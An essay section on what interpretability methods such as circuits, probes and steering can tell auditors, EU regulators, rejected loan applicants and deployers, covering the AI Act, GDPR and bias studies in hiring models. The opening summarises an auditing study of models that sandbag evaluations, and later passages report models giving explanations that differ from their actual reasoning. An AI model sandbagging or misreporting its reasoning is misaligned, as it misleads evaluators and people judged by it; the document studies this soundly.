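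*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors a much harder task. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test, which could lead evaluators to pass a dangerous model as safe. The auditors received five models, some of which were sandbagging, and had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and activations. They classified one model correctly. Linear probes, which read activations, correctly flagged one sandbagger but also wrongly flagged harmless models, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

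They then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger. This is useful to a developer who wants to remove sandbagging, but it is weaker evidence for an auditor because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too.

None of these results shows a circuit exposing a secret. Most of the helpful internal tools, such as features and probes, identify a single state without tracing the steps around it. This is limited evidence against circuits, because these games didn't seriously test them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results from such games can vary a lot with how researchers implanted the secret, and that it is unclear whether the results apply to faults that arise naturally.

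### Does an auditor need the weights?

The access an auditor needs depends on the method, and each level allows different experiments:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Experience in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Vary the prompts and read the answers | Enough for some hidden behaviours |
| Control over the format | Begin the model's answer for it, or have it write the user's message | Best results for an AI agent, with a second AI system writing the inputs |
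| Reading activations | Use probes and autoencoder features | Helpful on some models, misleading on others |
| Changing activations | Steer the model, patch activations and search for circuits | Steering gave mixed results; circuits had no serious trial |
| Training | Fine-tune the model on examples | Most effective method against sandbagging, but with false alarms |

An auditor who checks a lender for discrimination may need only the first level and information about the applicants that the model never had. The second level is easy to overlook. A company can grant it without revealing any weights, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer it.

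To search for a circuit, an auditor has to read and replace activations throughout the network, and the faster methods also need gradients. She doesn't need her own copy of the weights, because the company could run her experiments on its computers, but she has to be able to choose the experiments. If the company chooses the search method, the measure of success and the size of the circuit, those choices may determine what she finds.

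A second auditor needs the same access to the same version of the model to check the first one's work. Testing whether a claim is filable also takes many circuit searches. For GPT-2 small, Mahale had to run 1,320, and each supplied circuits for up to 12 combinations of threshold and measure of success.

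## Can a circuit show a regulator what the law asks about?

Within the limits of the law, a regulator can compel a company to hand over information that an ordinary auditor could only request. In the European Union, many of the regulator's powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law whose main duties cover "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring, hiring and university admissions. Few of its provisions require the kind of knowledge a circuit provides. The regulator's clearest why-question, whether a system discriminates, comes from older law, and researchers have begun to look for the answer inside language models.

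### When the duties start

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the three above. For AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

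Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, so an old lending model could remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026.

### Sorting the provisions

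Zednik's four questions fit the Act's provisions only roughly, because a single provision often covers several kinds of knowledge:

| Provision | Information it covers | Question | Would a circuit help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | The system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them | How, in outline; why, in Marr's wider sense | Perhaps with the logic, not with the reasons |
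| Annex IV, point 2(e) | Technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | What and why | Seldom |
| Article 10 | What the company assumes its data measure, and biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination | Why | Sometimes |
| Article 13 | Accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | What | No |
| Article 13 | The hardware the system needs | Where, in part | No |
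| Article 14(4)(c) | How to interpret an output correctly | What and why | Seldom |
| Article 92 | Whether a general-purpose model complies or poses a systemic risk | Any of the four | Perhaps |

Annex IV lists the technical documentation companies must prepare for high-risk systems. Its phrase "general logic" sounds like a how-question, but a lender could plausibly answer it without looking inside the network. It might write that a neural network trained on past loans uses an applicant's details to estimate the risk of default. This describes the system people designed but not the procedure the network learned. If a regulator insisted on the learned procedure, a circuit could serve as evidence, though Mahale's results for GPT-2 small suggest the filing might change with the analyst's settings.

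The same point of Annex IV covers the reasons for design choices and what the company designed the system to optimise. Both belong to Marr's wider why-question and are part of what Kasirzadeh's rejected job candidate wanted to know. The company has to supply this information.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system while it is in use must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A circuit might count as such a tool. But an employee who sees a RISK value of 0.794 needs to know that it is relatively high and when to distrust it. A warning that the system often misjudges self-employed applicants would be more useful than a list of attention heads. The employee must also be able to disregard the output, which requires authority as well as knowledge.

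The where-question gets little attention. Article 13 covers the computing resources and hardware a system needs, but these don't identify the country where the servers are. A circuit doesn't show the country either, though a regulator could find it in a hosting contract or server records.

### Can a regulator demand access to a model's internals?

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's documents do not establish whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which one program uses another. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

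Article 92 doesn't mention weights, activations or gradients. "Further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include them, but a company could argue that an interface for sending prompts is sufficient. Source code alone would not let an expert search for a circuit, because what the model learned is in the weights. The article also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for these evaluations, and those rules could settle which internals its experts may examine.

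The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commits signatories to giving evaluation teams adequate access, including to activations and gradients where appropriate. That access would be enough to search for a circuit, but the Code doesn't require a circuit as evidence.

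Other authorities oversee high-risk systems, and for a regulated lender the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Under Article 74, the supervisor gets full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its tasks require. It gets the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. If the lender built its system on another company's general-purpose model and the supervisor can't get information about that model, it can turn to the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever information the office considers relevant.

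The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" for many systems whose maker also built the underlying model. This new power comes closer to requiring an explanation of how a system works, but the provision doesn't specify what kind of explanation is enough. It also largely excludes systems from regulated financial institutions.

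Article 77 may be the most useful provision on discrimination. It lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a high-risk system's documentation. If the documentation doesn't show whether anyone has broken the law, they can ask for technical tests of the system. The article doesn't specify the type of test, so a test could be as simple as submitting invented applications.

### What counts as discrimination?

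Under EU equality law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

A regulator can detect the disadvantage from outcome statistics by comparing how often a system accepts people from different groups, ideally among people with similar qualifications. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, but data protection law restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment lets more companies, including deployers of high-risk systems, use such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary, and not if other data, including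 synthetic data such as records of invented loan applicants, would work as well.

In a paired-applicant test, two applications are identical except for a detail that signals a protected characteristic, usually the name. If the system accepts one and rejects the other, that detail changed the decision. The test is closer to the question about direct discrimination, although a name can also suggest a person's age or social class.

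Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) show in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* that researchers can learn a lot from models' decisions alone. They gave 29 language models candidate profiles for 177 occupations that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability. Models with the usual further training after next-token prediction selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In earlier experiments, human employers had given Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The racial gap in the models ran in the opposite direction from the human one, so a regulator who assumed that models copy human prejudice would have predicted it wrongly.

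The same study compared ten models before and after the further training, and found that the training enlarged all three gaps. It also examined the internals of three models. At the last layer of Olmo-3-32B, the training had shifted the contribution of being Black or female towards hiring, and that of being disabled slightly against it. In all three models, the average shift across layers was least favourable for disability. These internal results agree with the models' decisions but weren't needed to detect the gaps. The researchers also looked for a possible cause in Olmo-3's training data, and found that 40% fewer examples in the safety-related part advocated equality for disabled people than for racial groups. That is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it by retraining a model on different data.

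### Looking for race inside a model

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for the internal variable that represents an applicant's race. They had two small language models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, decide on invented applicants to 20 universities and 40 kinds of job. Each profile contained qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

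To measure bias, the researchers submitted each profile of qualifications with a name from each of the four groups. A profile's score was the standard deviation of the four decisions, multiplied by 100. It was 0 if all four decisions were the same, 43.3 if one differed from the other three, and 50 if they split two against two. The bias score was the average over all profiles. For example, if 30 profiles in 100 split three to one and the rest didn't split, the bias score would be 13.0. Gemma's score for university admissions was 13.5.

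The researchers then looked for a part of the model's activations that acts as a variable for race. An activation in Gemma is a list of 2,048 numbers at each position. They trained a program to divide it into two components, one for race and one for everything else, and tested the division by combining two applicants:

*new activation = race component from applicant A + remaining component from applicant B*

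If the division is right, the model should decide as if B had A's name. At the best layer, it did so 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best result in LLaMA was 72%.

With this component, the researchers could change how Gemma treated applicants:

| Gemma, university admissions | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
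| Original model | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% | 13.5 |
| Race component set to the average over all groups | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% | 5.8 |
| Race component removed | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% | 2.6 |
| Random component of the same size removed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last row shows that a low score can be misleading, because a model that rejects everyone treats all races equally. Averaging the race component also reduced the score for hiring, from 8.6 to 5.3, but removing it made Gemma reject every candidate. Telling the model not to discriminate raised the score to 19.6 for admissions and 20.3 for hiring. In LLaMA, averaging reduced the bias in admissions by 32% but didn't work for hiring.

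The component found for admissions also worked on Gemma's hiring decisions, where it lowered the bias score by 63%. But it failed when the researchers presented the same kind of admissions profile as a bulleted list, where the bias score fell only because the average acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race openly, averaging the race component worked about as well as averaging the whole activation, so isolating the component no longer gave an advantage. A regulator who located race in a model using one application form could not assume that the finding held for another form.

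### A single direction that held up better

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that the internal correction was simpler and transferred better. The study used 111 real CVs from IT workers and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias, and in the simplest tests the models showed almost none. Gaps in interview rates appeared when the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. With an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps could appear even in models that had been fair when they reasoned in writing first. The gaps reached 12 percentage points when averaged over four versions of the anti-bias instruction, and 15 for particular combinations of model, context and instruction. They consistently favoured Black over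 White candidates and women over men.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A regulator who accepted a model's stated reasons as an explanation would have missed the bias.

To correct it, the researchers ran four open models on a separate set of artificial texts. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for one group from the average for the other, which gave one direction for race and one for gender. They then moved every new activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions:

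*new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction*

Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 3 and 1 on the race direction. The midpoint is 2, so an activation at 2.7 moves to 2 and keeps all its other information. The researchers made this change at every layer and for every token. The remaining gaps were typically under one percentage point and always under 2.5. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

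This method edits the whole model, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the last token. The models were also much larger. Either difference could explain why this method transferred better. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same models and prompts.

### Are these circuits?

Neither study found a circuit. Karvonen and Marks used a single direction for each characteristic at each layer. The race component in Nguyen and Tan had 500 dimensions in Gemma, about a quarter of the available space, and 1,000 in LLaMA. Both studies identified an intermediate state and showed that changing it affects the decision. Neither traced how the model gets from a name to that state, or from the state to "Yes" or "No", so they give only part of a how-answer. *GKnow* (2026) applies circuit analysis to gender. It separates factual gender, as in "woman" and "she", from stereotypes such as linking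 "nurse" with "she", but these stereotypes are associations between words rather than hiring decisions.

For a regulator, a circuit would add little to the basic finding. In both studies, changing the names had revealed the bias before anyone examined the models' internals, and a regulator can change names without access to activations. The internal methods mainly gave developers a possible way to fix the bias.

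An experiment by Karvonen and Marks shows how internal evidence can add to the evidence from a model's decisions. They removed the candidates' names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. This gap alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race, because the colleges also differ in prestige and specialities. But the gap shrank greatly when the researchers applied the correction for race, which they had derived from texts that didn't mention these colleges. This suggests the models had inferred race from the college. The race direction might also carry other information that differs between the colleges, so the result isn't proof, but it is stronger evidence than the decisions alone.

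The lender faces this problem because its applicants' letters contain several clues to where they live. A tester who can't vary one characteristic alone in the input may be able to vary it alone inside the model.

### Why a representation of race doesn't settle the matter

A system can discriminate unlawfully without representing race. Take the assessor that scored applicants only by district, giving 0.8 to Dockside and 0.3 to Hillside. Suppose 70% of one ethnic group live in Dockside, compared with 20% of another. The first group's average score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the second's is 0.40. A regulator looking inside the network would find a variable for district but none for race. The second group would still be disadvantaged, and whether that was lawful would depend on whether the lender could justify using the district. So even a perfect search that finds no variable for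 race doesn't prove that the system is lawful.

Conversely, a model can represent race without using it to decide. Gemma-2-9B sorted names into four racial groups with 95% accuracy in one of the formats that Shan and Mueller tried, and it kept this ability after the edits that reduced its stereotypes. Recognising a group and stereotyping it are therefore at least partly separate. A model needs to recognise groups to answer a harmless question about the origin of a surname.

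A variable inside a model may differ between groups without causing different decisions, even when changing that variable can change the decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, derived a direction for competence by comparing activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with activations for statements by beginners. Strengthening this direction raised the share of IT candidates that Gemma-2-2B would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and reversing it cut the share to 24.8%. In the hiring task, internal competence scores differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

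With only 111 CVs, the study could have missed a small gap in hiring. The internal evidence is also uneven. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher scores on the general competence direction than accepted ones. For a second task, in which users asked professional questions, the paper's text describes internal differences by race, but a figure caption reports no significant differences by race or gender.

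Fuentes and Mueller count an internal difference as bias in itself, because race and gender should not affect a judgment of someone's competence. They warn that unusual prompts or further training could make the difference show up in a model's behaviour. The CV experiments support this warning, since an ordinary company description was enough to produce a gap. An internal difference gives a regulator good reason to test the system again with more realistic applications, but it does not establish that anyone has been treated less favourably.

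## What does a circuit tell the people who use a system or are judged by it?

A regulator can order more tests, but a rejected applicant usually has only a letter with the decision. Zednik thinks the applicant needs to know which factors contributed to the decision, not how the system works. When he wrote, legal scholars disputed whether European Union law gave applicants a right to any explanation. The EU's highest court has since ruled that it does.

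### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and disclosed a score. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information showed her to have very good credit, so it can't have explained the refusal. In 2019 another Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR by explaining too little. The company added nothing, and the Vienna authorities responsible for enforcing the decision considered its original answer good enough. CK sued again, and in 2022 the Vienna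 court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, which rules out a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

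This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas in Zednik's example a bank employee decides on the loan. But in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), this applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank therefore can't avoid the duty just by having an employee approve whatever the RISK value indicates.

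### Did the court side with Zednik?

The ruling supports Zednik on one point. The court held that a description of every step, which is close to his definition of a complete answer to a how-question, would be inadequate, so a lender could not satisfy CK with a list of 26 attention heads.

However, the court objected to the length and difficulty of such an answer, not to its subject. It also wrote that people have a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism" behind a decision. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the company used their data. Zednik had read the GDPR as giving applicants no right to know how a system processes their data, a reading that looks too narrow after this ruling. A short, accurate answer about how the system works might be acceptable, for example that the lender's system groups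 applicants by district and then compares incomes within each group.

The court's own suggestion is different again. In Zednik's terms, telling someone what would have happened with different data is part of the answer to a what-question. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a RISK value above 0.50, and runs a rejected application again with one detail changed at a time:

| Change to the application | RISK | Decision |
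|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | Refused |
| €4,000 more income a year | 0.49 | Accepted |
| No missed payment in 2024 | 0.41 | Accepted |
| An address in another district | 0.60 | Refused |

The applicant learns that the missed payment mattered most of the three and the address hardly at all. If she never missed a payment, she can have the record corrected and ask for a new decision. The lender did not have to look inside the system or show which regularity its scores track. For her purposes, a small part of the what-answer serves most of the purpose that Zednik assigns to the why-answer.

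Such counterfactuals can mislead if they ignore how a person's circumstances are connected. Someone who changes jobs to earn €4,000 more will have spent less time with her employer, and the system may count that against her. Counterfactuals also depend on running the real system. Lenders could use an approximation such as LIME instead, but Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that it rationalises a decision without explaining it. LIME can give two applicants different weights for the same factor, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the principles a company "actually applied".

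That phrase is also the best argument for having someone understand how the system works, even if the applicant doesn't. CK received a simple explanation that apparently had nothing to do with the result used against her. A lender could likewise tell an applicant that her address made no difference, while its system inferred her district from her school and employer. She couldn't discover this from the table.

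### Article 86 and its awkward start date

The AI Act adds a second right, which applies even when the decision is not fully automated. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, covers the high-risk uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It applies when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

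A circuit would help little with either purpose. The system's role depends on how the lender uses it, such as whether employees may overrule the score and how often they do. The main elements of the decision may include considerations that were never entered into the system.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it should matter most when a person makes the decision and the score is only one of several things they consider.

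Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that they would have this right from 2 August 2026. That date still stands, at least on paper, because the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the FPF, a data protection think tank, also shows the general starting date as unchanged.

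But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so Article 86 will probably apply to very little until they take effect in December 2027. Even then, an applicant rejected with the help of an exempt older system may have to rely on the GDPR.

The GDPR may change too. In July, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, reported that proposed amendments were still before the Council and the European Parliament. One proposal would have weakened the article on automated decisions, but EDRi reports that a draft among the member states dropped it.

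### From many prompts to one refusal

Both rights concern one decision about one person, while most circuits describe how a model behaves on average over a set of prompts. Suppose researchers patch the variable for an applicant's district and find that RISK changes by 0.10 on average. The district might shift everybody's value by 0.10, or it might shift one applicant in five by 0.50 and leave the others unchanged. An applicant who was refused can't tell from the average whether her district affected her value.

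Circuits for a single prompt come closer to what she needs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced such circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can write about only the prompts for which the method works, but a lender must give an explanation to everyone who has a right to one.

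Even a good single-prompt circuit doesn't give an applicant grounds to contest the decision. It might show that words about the harbour activated a feature that raised her RISK value. To object, she needs more, such as evidence that the lender had the wrong address or that its use of addresses unjustifiably disadvantages an ethnic group. A lender that relied on circuits might also be able to pick a convenient one, because different reasonable settings often led to conflicting claims about GPT-2 small.

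BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 should be good enough for someone to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain to the authorities. It cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that a person's other rights often determine what they have to be told. Someone with a right to correct her data needs to see any errors in it, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination needs to see the factors in the decision. These rights are a better guide to what to explain than the question "why", because an applicant with a false missed payment on her record needs a different explanation from one who suspects discrimination.

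BEUC's demanding list of contents includes the purpose of the system, the specific data and other inputs, and how these led to the outcome. The last item is partly a how-question, but BEUC wants the answer so that people can find faults in the decision. A lender could usually provide that answer by comparing outcomes.

### Can non-experts use these tools?

The problem may only be that researchers present their results badly. Two groups have built tools that make the inside of a language model easier to explore, and tested them on people who don't study these models professionally.

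*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets people do activation patching in a web browser. It shows a grid with a cell for each layer and token of a prompt, and each cell lists the words the model would be most likely to predict if it stopped at that layer. A user can run one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum, then drag a cell from the first grid into the second. Dropping it in the right place changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

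In a study of 61 people without formal training in AI, 32 randomly chosen participants used PatchLens with a guided tutorial. The other 29 used Transformer Explainer, an established interactive page about the parts of a transformer. Afterwards everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, such as whether a confident model is also correct.

| Result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
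|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Own rating of their understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

Guessing would have produced about three correct answers. The difference in knowledge was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 fewer correct answers for PatchLens to 0.3 more. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

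The PatchLens users were more willing to experiment than the Transformer Explainer users. They also rated their understanding slightly higher, but they scored lower. Their ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one topic for the Transformer Explainer users. The researchers didn't test these differences topic by topic, so this is only a hint that handling a model's internals can make people overconfident.

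In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, one student gave a model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" followed by "pilot:". "Steward" ranked high in several of the model's intermediate predictions, but the final prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot". The student had found what looked like a stereotype but was unsure how to generalize from it. A rejected applicant who saw something similar inside a lender's model would have the same difficulty, and would also not know whether it had affected her.

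*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a tool that uses a second AI model to explain circuits and other analyses in plain language. Eighteen computer science undergraduates tested the tool in sessions of about an hour. They rated three pages, one of them about circuits, and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. The self-described novices got 95% right, the intermediate group 98%, and the experts 100%.

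Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts, but the evidence for this is weak. They report no comparison group without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy. With only 18 people and nearly perfect scores across the group, a gap would be hard to detect. The students also relied on the person running the session for context, and the main circuit diagram overwhelmed many of them.

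The content of the explanations is a bigger worry. For the prompt "The capital of France is", ELIA describes early features for "article usage" and country-related words, then later ones for "geographical knowledge". A lender's version might describe early features that recognised words about income and later ones that assessed financial knowledge. An applicant could answer every question about that text correctly and still not know what to dispute.

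No participant in either study was asked to understand or contest a decision about themselves. The studies therefore don't show whether a better presentation would help people affected by such decisions, but the participants' difficulties give little reason to expect that it would.

### Asking the model how it did it

If the lender uses a language model, it would be much easier to ask the model for its reasons, but this is risky. Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a small example of the risk. They asked the model for 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95.

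They found two parallel routes. One estimated the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get around 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This method is correct, but they had observed the model using a different one. A plausible reason is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic by getting answers right in training, so its explanation doesn't have to match its method.

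One sum doesn't show how often such accounts are wrong, and the researchers traced the routes with a substitute network that only approximates the model. But Claude 4 Sonnet didn't mention race or gender in the CV experiments, which also suggests that such accounts can be wrong.

A circuit can help an applicant who never sees it. Specialists can use it to check a model's explanation of itself, and she needs only the result, which here is a warning that the explanation may be wrong. If a chatbot rejects her application and gives her income as the reason, she should ask the lender to run the application again with a higher income.

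### Leaving it to an expert witness

Zednik proposes expert witnesses as a fallback for laypeople, and CK's case shows how this might work in practice. The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

The expert asked for the data the company had processed about CK, the formula, and the value she had received for each factor. The expert also asked which data the company treated as equivalent, for example by giving everyone in a certain age range the same value. The company was to provide a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

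Most of this concerns inputs and outputs. With a neural network, the formula would be a huge number of weights and useless to CK, but the list of other scores would be as useful as before. If people with nearly the same data got much better scores, something in the company's account would be wrong.

The CJEU did not make the expert's list the standard for what CK herself must receive. It ruled separately that a company claiming that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance. This arrangement suits Zednik's proposal, because an expert can confidentially examine material that the applicant never sees.

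The applicant still needs the explanation. The CJEU reasoned that people have to understand why a decision was made before they can contest it, and someone who doesn't understand this can't judge whether a lawsuit is worth the trouble. CK was arguing about €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's. Few people would pay an expert to help with such a small, long dispute.

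A judge can follow a list of similar applicants with different scores, but has no obvious way to choose between two experts who testify to different circuits for the same system. Experts would do better to begin with the system's behaviour and examine its internals only if a specific question remained, such as whether the system had used a letter's mention of a school as a clue to the district. They should then show that the finding holds when the method changes.

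### Operators and deployers

Users' questions are easier to answer. The bank teller needs to know what to enter and what will come out, and can usually find this in a manual. When the manual doesn't cover a case, the teller or the developer can try a few inputs.

In the pilot test of PatchLens, for example, two participants lost confidence in the tool after prompts ending in a blank space gave misleading results. Lincroft and colleagues changed the software to clean up the spaces automatically, so that later users didn't need to know about the problem.

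Knowledge of a circuit can occasionally improve a system's manual. For example, researchers used the name circuit in GPT-2 small to discover that repeating the recipient's name causes errors. An operator could follow the advice to mention the recipient only once without knowing about attention heads, though someone would first have to test it on ordinary texts.

The deployer has to know what an output means and when to rely on it. For the loan officer, the best evidence is what happened to earlier borrowers. Suppose 200 of them had RISK values between 0.75 and 0.85, and 158, or 79%, defaulted. On the whole, then, a value of 0.794 can be read as about a 79% chance of default. But if 40 of the 200 were self-employed and only 20 of those defaulted, the system greatly overstates the risk for self-employed people. A circuit could not have revealed this, because it contains no information about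 who repaid.

These figures are hard to get for the applicants who matter here, because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and it refuses most of those with high values. It may have to approve a few of these applicants as an experiment, or use records from when it was less strict.

Babic and colleagues argue that deployers can reasonably trust a system that nobody understands, as long as it is reliable and its use is justifiable. They compare such a system to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, relying instead on trials and drug regulators. They add that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust. In their example, a simple, transparent program allocates donor organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars, so anyone who understood the program would trust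 it less.

The second example counts somewhat against them, because ordinary trials might have missed the fault if few patients drove red sports cars. Someone should still look inside the system for such faults, though it needn't be the deployer.

Teaching deployers how a system works may not make them better at deciding when to rely on it. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, who gave people a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and what its limitations are. The lesson didn't make them less likely to follow wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. Lincroft and colleagues also cite studies with better results, including one in which a two-hour workshop helped students judge a model's answers more accurately. The loan officer would probably gain more from seeing twenty past cases in which the system was wrong than from learning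 how it works.

### Whose data did the developer use?

The GDPR's term "data subject" covers anyone whose personal data a company processes, including CK, while Zednik's "data-subjects" are only the people in the training data. An earlier applicant who wants to know which of her data the lender used should start with the lender's files, and the GDPR lets her ask for a copy of her data.

A circuit can't replace the files, because the weights don't contain a list of the records used to train them. Finding a variable for missed payments in a circuit doesn't reveal whose missed payments the system learned from.

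The question is harder for a language model trained on text from the internet, which isn't organized by person. If the training text is public, people can search it. ELIA includes a tool for OLMo, a model whose training text anyone can download. The tool converts the user's prompt into a list of numbers and retrieves the training documents with the most similar lists. Eidt and Feldhus present these documents as possible sources of the model's answer. But a document can be similar to the prompt without having affected the answer, and the developers of most commercial models don't publish their training text.

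Training-data attribution tries to measure the effect itself. In principle, the developer trains the model again without one record and compares the results:

*influence of a record = output of the model − output of a model trained without the record*

If an applicant's RISK value is 0.794 and would have been 0.791 had the model been trained without one earlier borrower's record, that record raised the value by 0.003. Retraining a large model without each record in turn would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the difference from gradients.

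An applicant could learn which earlier cases counted against her from estimates of each training record's influence on the decision, but most data subjects need to know whether their records were used at all. A record with an influence of zero is still in the training data, and its owner still has rights over it. People could also try to get the model to repeat their address. If it reproduces a long and unusual passage about them word for word, the passage was almost certainly in the training text. They learn very little if it doesn't, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data.

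A person who finds her data can ask the company to correct or erase it. But deleting the record from the files doesn't change the weights, so whatever the model learned from it remains until the developer retrains or edits the model.
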